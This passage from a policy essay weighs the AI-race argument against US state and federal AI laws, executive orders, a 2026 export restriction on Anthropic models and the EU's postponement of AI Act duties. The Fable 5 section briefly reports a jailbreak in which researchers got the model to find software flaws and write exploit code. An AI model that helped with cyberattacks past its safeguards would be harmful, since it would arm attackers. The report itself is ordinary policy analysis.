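SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and report dangerous incidents to the state within 72 hours. They would also have needed a way to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction by imposing a form of liability on developers (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes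 High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

Some opponents cited the race with China, as Andreessen Horowitz did on the website it paid for. OpenAI wanted the federal government to write such rules instead, so that America would keep its lead. Others worried about California's lead over other places. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said after the veto that the bill would have put "California's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk." This is the economic version of the race argument applied to one state. If an AI company moved to Texas, California would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the move wouldn't shrink the United States' lead over China.

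Newsom (2024) did not cite the race with China in his veto message. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even when it performed "the most basic functions." He also wanted rules to rest on better evidence about what AI systems can do. He mentioned that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation, but he named no rival, and the only race he mentioned was the one "to regulate a technology still in its infancy." He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He may have had reasons he didn't state, though he could easily have cited China.

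### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One section would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing nearly any law that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. General laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied. The House proposed no federal AI rules to replace the blocked laws. The bill was more than a thousand pages long, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, later said she had not known about the ban and would have opposed it.

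Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. Every provision in a budget bill must mainly concern federal money, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on grants. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have to pause their AI laws.

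Opponents feared that his wording also endangered the $42.45 billion that Congress had set aside in 2021 for the same programme, Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD). The condition would have put the most pressure on the states whose voters elected its sponsors. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) quotes two conservative commentators who pointed out that small, rural, conservative states need this money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass."

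Cruz and his allies argued that America had to beat China and that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules. They also cited a precedent from 1998, when Congress temporarily barred states from taxing internet access. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed them, objecting to the loss of powers that their states were already using. Dario Amodei, who shares the fear of a Chinese lead, called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt," because AI would change radically in that time. He wanted Congress to pass a transparency rule for frontier developers before it took any power away from the states.

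In late June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses. She then decided that the exemptions were too weak, abandoned the deal and proposed removing the whole provision. Before dawn on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

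That margin makes the moratorium look more unpopular than it was. After the compromise collapsed, the moratorium's supporters knew they would lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. But the vote did let senators decide on the ban by itself, which the budget process had nearly prevented.

Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders considered adding a ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Trump urged them on, writing online that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race." A defence bill suits a claim about national survival, but using one to pass the ban has the same procedural fault as using a budget bill. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders left the ban out.

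### What a president can do without Congress

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could win only if they were free of "cumbersome regulation." He asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directed federal officials to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress passed one.

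Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a president generally cannot cancel state laws by decree. Trump did not try to. He instead told federal officials to sue states, withhold money from them, publish a list of state laws they consider bad, and look for existing federal powers that might override state rules.

**Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Pam Bondi announced it in a memo to her staff in January 2026, according to CBS News's *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Bullock had predicted that the task force would struggle to find good cases, because companies can sue over burdensome state laws themselves and he knew of none that had yet challenged the most prominent ones.

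The Justice Department first went to court against a state AI law in April 2026, when it joined a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado. In August it supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported the filing while a judge was deciding whether to suspend the ban. The judge refused on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signing to sue, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, AI Challenge Watch's page on the case. The judge did not say whether the ban violates free speech, as xAI claims, and the company has appealed.

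**A list of "onerous" laws.** The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish an evaluation listing "onerous" state AI laws, including those that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs." Much of the rest of the order depends on this list, because officials need it to decide which states lose broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission's deadline for considering a national disclosure standard also starts when the list is published. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted in late April that the list had been due six weeks earlier.

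**Broadband money.** About $21 billion of the BEAD broadband programme remained after states planned their new networks, for other purposes such as mapping and making service affordable. Trump told the Commerce Department to deny these funds to any state with a listed law, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Bullock thought this part of the order was the most likely to affect state legislation, because a state might drop a bill to avoid the risk of losing the money.

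Officials have so far delayed the money for everyone, including states with no AI laws. The notice setting out the AI condition and guidance on how states may spend the funds were both due in March 2026, but neither appeared. In April the commerce secretary said he expected a plan within two months, and the head of the agency in charge promised guidance "this summer." On September 4 the agency said more guidance was not coming right away, as Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. Later that month six senators, including two Republicans, asked for an explanation, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). The AI condition may not have caused the delay, since the agency said in March that it needed more time to review comments.

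**Existing federal powers.** Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July 2026 repeated the complaint about such laws and singled out Colorado's statute, which the state had already repealed.

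Trump's advisers were also to draft a bill for Congress, but they could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, most data centre matters or how states buy and use AI. Bullock notes that these exceptions apply only to the proposed bill, so the task force may still sue over a child safety law. The White House attacked California's SB 53 by name in a leaked draft of the order and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as "purely speculative," but neither passage was in the order Trump signed.

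Civil society groups have opposed preemption throughout. EPIC, a privacy organisation, has contested every federal attempt at it since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### Colorado's law, which never took effect

The only state law that Trump criticised by name in the order, Colorado's SB 24-205, already faced opposition within the state. Passed in May 2024, it was the first comprehensive state AI statute. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and the businesses that used their systems would have had to guard against "algorithmic discrimination," such as a program rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men. They would also have had to assess the risks and report problems to the attorney general.

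Governor Jared Polis signed the bill while complaining that it created a "complex compliance regime," as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recounts in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He and other state officials worried about innovation and competition, according to CFO Dive. In 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, to allow time for revisions. A working group that Polis appointed delivered a new draft in March 2026, but StateScoop reported in April that no legislator had introduced a bill based on it.

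xAI sued on April 9, and the federal government joined two weeks later. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, added that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers." His remark might persuade voters, but winning a race is not a constitutional ground for striking down a state law.

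On April 27 the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) halted the case. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had agreed with xAI to delay enforcement, and the court ordered him to take no action over violations until two weeks after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law the legislature passed in that session.

Senators then introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records four committee votes, six amendments and final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

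The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the risk-management requirements. Businesses must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against the person, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

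Legislators debated and voted on the replacement, so it did not bypass the legislature, although thirteen days gave its opponents little time to organise. The agreement on enforcement came closer to doing so, because it suspended a law that the legislature had not yet written. The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Weiser scheduled a hearing on its detailed rules for October 26, but enforcement was still on hold that month, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

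Colorado's officials wanted a narrower law before Trump or xAI intervened, so federal pressure can't explain the whole change. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the change to both industry opposition and the lawsuit. The lawsuit probably affected the timing most, because a working group's draft that nobody had introduced became law within five weeks of the suit.

### A three-year freeze in exchange for audits

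On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from applying their own laws on AI development. In exchange, the largest developers would have to be more open about their models and accept audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies to audit. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

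| Measure | State laws affected | Length | What it offered in exchange | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specifically on AI | 10 years | Nothing | The Senate rewrote it |
| Senate version, June 2025 | The same, in states that took new broadband money | 10 years, or 5 in the failed compromise | $500 million in grants | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
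| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Laws that federal officials consider onerous | Until a president cancels the order | A proposal for a national standard | No state law overturned by October 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development | 3 years | Transparency duties and audits twice a year | Still a draft at the November elections |

The draft's freeze is much narrower than the moratorium. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as covering state laws "related to AI development," which would include SB 53 but presumably not a rule on how an employer uses a hiring program. Colorado's law would be hard to classify because it puts duties on both developers and users. The freeze is also shorter. Congress would have three years to show that federal oversight works, whereas the moratorium would have let it do nothing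 for a decade before the states got their powers back.

Obernolte and Trahan also reject much of the race argument. Twice-yearly audits would be a heavier duty than anything in SB 53, and they would fall on the companies that are supposed to win the race. The freeze addresses only the complaint that too many governments are making rules.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected to losing state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." The exchange also carries a risk for the public, because a freeze can begin on the day the president signs, while useful audits require qualified auditors and agreed methods. If those took a year to prepare, developers would spend the first year of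 the three-year freeze with neither state rules nor working federal ones.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Any bill this Congress leaves unfinished will lapse. Trahan will then be in the majority, but most of the resistance to her draft came from her own party. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep multiplying and thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard with tougher oversight.

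### The case for one national rule

A person could support preemption for reasons unrelated to competition with China. A developer usually sells the same model throughout the country, so rules that differ from state to state impose costs that a single rule would not. States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024, according to figures from the tracking firm Multistate.ai cited by S&P Global.

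These costs hurt small firms most. Suppose complying with one state's law costs $20,000 a year in legal work. Complying with fifty different laws would then cost $1 million a year. That is less than 0.01% of the $13 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025, but a fifth of the budget of a startup that spends $5 million a year. A patchwork of state laws could therefore protect the largest companies from competition, which most supporters of those laws don't want.

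Another objection to state AI laws is that they can affect people who cannot vote in the state that passed them. A developer that can't make a separate model for each state may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If that state were California, Californians would in effect regulate AI for Texans.

These are good arguments, but companies may face fewer than fifty different sets of duties. When states copy one another, as New York did with many of California's rules for frontier developers, a company can do the work once. Many state AI laws also cover unrelated subjects, such as election deepfakes and how state agencies buy software, so they never apply to the same company. And legislators can exempt small firms, as California did for most of SB 53. The cost to companies depends on how much the laws conflict, and counting states or laws doesn't measure that.

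The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer from this that states may not burden such commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause. Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws violate it, and Trump repeated the claim in his order.

Bullock thinks this argument would probably fail against the best-known laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law is generally valid unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses over outsiders, and even critics of the AI laws rarely accuse them of that. An older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), lets courts strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The law in that case required growers to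 pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona. To strike down an AI safety law under the same test, a judge would have to decide that it hardly makes anyone safer, a judgement courts usually leave to legislators.

If one rule is better than fifty, Congress has to write it. The patchwork argument supports a strict national standard as much as a light one, and it doesn't justify removing state laws years before a replacement exists. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that each new state law adds a group that will fight to keep it, so waiting makes a national agreement harder. That may be true, but companies that dislike the patchwork are among the strongest advocates of a federal law, and a ten-year ban on state laws would have given them relief without one, leaving them less reason to push for it.

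### What the states passed anyway

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked leading researchers to help California design a better approach. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* quotes Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises lawmakers, who said "it's not going away" and predicted that other states would copy the bill or do something similar.

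Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It uses the same computing threshold as that bill, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

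SB 53 leaves out the most demanding parts of SB 1047. It does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and it creates no new liability for harm a model causes. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, but he accepted a size threshold in SB 53, where the duties are mostly about disclosure. Bullock calls SB 53 a "light-touch" law that requires safety protocols every frontier developer already writes. If he is right, the law can hardly slow a developer enough to make it lose an AI race.

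New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the US Senate was debating the moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order, having agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*.

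Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. In August 2025, a month after the Senate's vote, Illinois also banned companies from offering therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to disclose in mass layoff notices whether AI was involved.

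Laws like these have little to do with who builds the most capable model first. Banning companies from selling AI therapy in Illinois does not bring China closer to superintelligence. Supporters of the economic version of the argument could answer that a country also wins by using AI widely, and that every restriction on use slows adoption. To apply that argument to the Illinois law, they would have to show that Americans benefit from the therapy it banned.

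## Rules shortened or postponed: the 2026 US review order and the EU AI Act

A government review before release affects the race much more directly than a ban on AI therapy, because a developer that waits for the review reaches its customers later. The Trump administration began preparing such a review in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

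Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies. Even so, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). White House staff drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily show the government their most capable models before public release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on May 20 that they would do so at least 90 days ahead.

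The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an AI executive order on May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). President Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead." He added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker," according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), which has the fullest version of his remarks.

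Twelve days later, on June 2, he signed an order with the same title and no ceremony.

### What changed between the two texts

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full leaked May draft. The signed order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Both texts are mostly about the government's own computer security.

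| Subject | Draft of May | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To lead in AI and not "stifle this innovation" with burdensome rules | Same |
| Federal cyber defence | New directives, more hiring, and a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair | Same |
| Models covered | Those above a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets, using classified tests of hacking ability | Same |
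| Government access | Up to 90 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days |
| Consultation on the review | Director of NIST, the federal standards institute | Commerce secretary, through that director |
| Compulsory licences | No authority to create them | Same |

The review period is the only important difference between the two versions. In both, the stated period is a maximum. It ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, not at public release, a detail most press reports missed. If a developer gives its model to banks and hospitals first, the government's review might therefore end well before the public release.

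Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, fairly set out critics' objections to the 90 days. A company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) might not have enough staff to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Officials who help choose the trusted partners can favour some companies over others. A voluntary review could also become a template for a compulsory one.

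Shortening the period addresses only the first of these objections. The government would have to examine the same number of models in a third of the time. The final text adds no protection against a licensing scheme, because the draft already ruled out using the order to create one. After the signing, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute still worried that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

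The critics had a point about the delay itself. A developer that held back a model for the full 90 days would give up nearly all of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December, but at most half of the lead that David Sacks claimed in June.

### Who stopped the first order

Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in March, called the president on the morning of the ceremony without telling White House staff. He warned that the review would slow innovation and help China, according to press reports summarised in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). Officials had thought Sacks supported the order until the night before, when he began to object that the review could one day become compulsory.

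The *Washington Post* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also talked Trump out of signing. Musk denied it and said he had spoken to the president only after the decision, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) says both conversations took place between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which does not settle whether they came before the decision. According to Semafor's sources, the industry's campaign worked because officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office already opposed slowing AI down.

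Other explanations have little to do with China. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation." Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives could not come to the ceremony. Another person asked why the Treasury, which is not a cybersecurity agency, had such a large role, and the signed order left that role unchanged.

The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with most to lose from a delay, had indicated that they favoured the voluntary review (Fortune, 2026). More than 60 conservatives, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, wanted compulsory testing.

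Nobody has publicly explained how the administration chose 30 days. Technology companies had reportedly asked for 14. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) treats the shorter period as a concession to the president's worry about Chinese competition but notes that the "core architecture" of the review survived. That seems right. People using the race argument delayed the order by twelve days and probably shortened the review, but they did not prevent it.

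An executive order needs no hearing or public comment, so Trump broke no rule by refusing to sign one. The cancellation still came close to bypassing the policy process, because a few private calls overrode the work of the officials who had prepared the text. Frazier and Rozenshtein object to how the decision was made more than to the decision itself. They think that until Congress passes a law, American AI policy will depend on whoever spoke to the president last.

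### Their case for a settled process

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the review has the drawbacks critics describe, but think it is worthwhile because of how dangerous frontier models could be to computer security. Frazier is not a neutral judge of the order, since he had earlier proposed a similar review with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. Their main reply to critics is that the government will be involved in AI even without a review. Officials will still want access to dangerous models, and without a process they will get it privately, on terms that differ from case to case. When something goes wrong, they will improvise under pressure. Frazier and Rozenshtein therefore see the choice as one between careful rules now and "indiscriminate and panicked" rules later.

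Sacks had argued on his podcast in May that approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist," because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. He accepted that such models were dangerous, but suspected "doomers" of using them to build a permanent bureaucracy. His description of the companies' behaviour was out of date by June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, but much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

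### The Fable 5 restriction

On the evening of June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government sent Anthropic a directive signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

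The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but if it is correct, the government took little away from attackers, who could have used Kimi instead.

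Lutnick relied on export control law, which governs the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers but never obtains its weights or code, and the Commerce Department had advised in three published opinions that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department lacked this power.

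Part of the legal basis was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the technology. Yet the directive covered all foreigners, including Canadians. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it.

The government withdrew the restriction in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On June 30 Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

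Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke these promises. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

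### Did avoiding a process lead to the crackdown?

The restriction looks like what Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted 17 days earlier. Opponents of the May draft feared a voluntary review would turn into a licence. A licence was then imposed under a different law, without published criteria or a chance for the company to respond first. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it a "de facto licensing regime." He does not say whether the decision was wise, since that depends on how serious the jailbreak was, but he thinks the lack of preparation and due process was a serious problem in any case.

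However, the cancelled ceremony cannot have caused the crackdown. The draft gave agencies 60 days to design the review, so if Trump had signed it on May 21, their deadline would have been July 20, more than five weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Officials had also already seen Fable 5, because the government helped test its safeguards before the launch. A review before release also could not have settled how to respond to a weakness that Amazon found afterwards.

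The episode is better evidence for a law than for the order that Trump first refused to sign. The law would specify who can stop a release, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal. Anthropic asked for such a process on the day it shut off the models, and accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Bullock wants Congress to start from the Great American AI Act, with stronger federal powers and a narrower freeze on state laws.

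Defenders of light regulation can argue that a government willing to switch off a popular product over one narrow jailbreak might also misuse a permanent licensing power. But a statute would at least give a company grounds to challenge a bad decision. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable 5 to return "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026), so he was not defending a lasting restriction.

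### What the EU postponed

In Europe, legislators had already passed the rules and were arguing about when they should apply. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. These systems include programs that help decide who gets a job, a university place or an essential service. The duties for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, toys and lifts were due to begin a year later.

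*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products by a year, to August 2, 2028. The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable, but the Council and Parliament changed that and other parts of its proposal, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) shows.

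| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other compliance tools are ready, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | By February 2, 2027 | By December 2, 2026 |
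| Teaching staff about AI | Companies lose the duty | Companies keep a weaker duty |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No new ban | Banned |

The ban on sexual images shows that the EU tightened some rules while loosening others. The law also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect and fine. But machinery makers will answer mainly to separate rules for their industry, and companies somewhat larger than small businesses get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

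The law firm Steptoe (2026) points out that the duties on general-purpose models, which already applied, did not change. For the most powerful models, these duties include safety testing and incident reports. Companies competing to build the best frontier model therefore kept most of their obligations, while companies selling hiring programs or medical devices got more time to comply. The delay fits the economic version of the race argument, in which a region wins by using AI widely, but does little to address the version in which Europe must reach superintelligence first.

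The postponement could be permanent for some systems. A company that has sold at least one unit of a type and model before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment program that comes onto the market in November 2027 could escape duties that would have applied to it under the original timetable. Many exemptions may not last long because software changes often, but companies now have a reason to avoid major changes.

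### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case for lighter European rules in his 2024 report on competitiveness. He wrote that too much regulation and paperwork "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs" (quoted in Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). EU leaders responded in November 2024 by calling for a "simplification revolution" in their Budapest declaration.

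Vice President JD Vance put pressure on Europe in his February 2025 Paris speech, when he warned that regulation could kill the AI industry and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He may have made Europeans more anxious about falling behind or about a dispute with Washington. But he cannot have started the push for simplification, because the Budapest declaration came before he took office.

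European companies also asked for relief. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, published detailed recommendations in June 2025. Its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) complained of missing standards and argued that legislators could assess the AI Act properly only once they were no longer under deadline pressure. In the Commission's consultation in the autumn of 2025, several business groups asked for later dates for high-risk systems, while citizens and non-governmental organisations disputed the need for a delay. Smaller businesses mostly wanted guidance and simpler compliance, not changes to the law.

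The Commission published its proposal on November 19, 2025, and negotiators reached a deal the following May. Parliament approved the law on June 16, 2026, and the Council on June 29, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The law came into force on July 27, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied.

Elected legislators debated the postponement publicly, changed it and voted on it, which makes it very different from a few calls to a president. The Commission did skip the usual separate impact assessment, on the grounds that its amendments were "technical in nature," though Parliament had asked for an assessment of every legislative proposal. Niestadt, a researcher in Parliament's research service, also describes the consultations as quite brief.

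### Competitiveness or late standards?

In the regulation itself, the EU justifies the postponement on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, for example, but an engineer needs to know which tests to run and what result is good enough. A harmonised standard supplies those details, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, companies would have had to guess, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same product differently.

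EU politicians also cited competitiveness when they presented the law. In the Council's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union." The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) describes the proposal as part of an agenda to boost Europe's competitiveness.

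Late standards are a sufficient reason for some delay, and people who do not speak for the industry also found this reason persuasive. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the extra time reasonable, and the EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of dealing with the Act's practical problems. But governments caused part of the problem by being slow to appoint the authorities that the Act required.

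The late standards explain the length of the delay less well. Under the Commission's plan, if standards had been ready on January 1, 2027, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun on July 1. Under the final law, they begin five months later, no matter how early the standards are ready. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for the fixed dates that legislators chose. But those were also the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, and fixed dates help everyone plan. They also protect the public, because the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

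Cost, rather than missing standards, explains the weaker duty to teach staff about AI and the lighter treatment of medium-sized companies. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that came from dropping the staff-training duty, which legislators later partly restored, and between €68 million and €204 million came from the later dates for high-risk systems. These savings matter to small firms, but the total is about what a single frontier AI training programme can cost, so they are unlikely to decide a race with America or China.

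Consumer and human rights groups thought those savings would harm the public. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said the changes went far beyond "targeted modification," and Amnesty objected that people would have even less protection against harmful systems. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring program in early 2027 can still use existing discrimination and data protection laws, but cannot rely on the testing that the AI Act would have required by then. If the standards are ready in 2027, the EU will need a different justification to postpone these duties again.

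## Exemptions for military AI and for data centres

Unlike a postponement, an exemption need not have an end date, even while the rule still binds everyone else. The race argument supports exempting whatever seems most urgent for winning. In the United States, that has meant military AI and the power supply of data centres, where mistakes can kill people or pollute the air.

### "Speed wins" at the Pentagon

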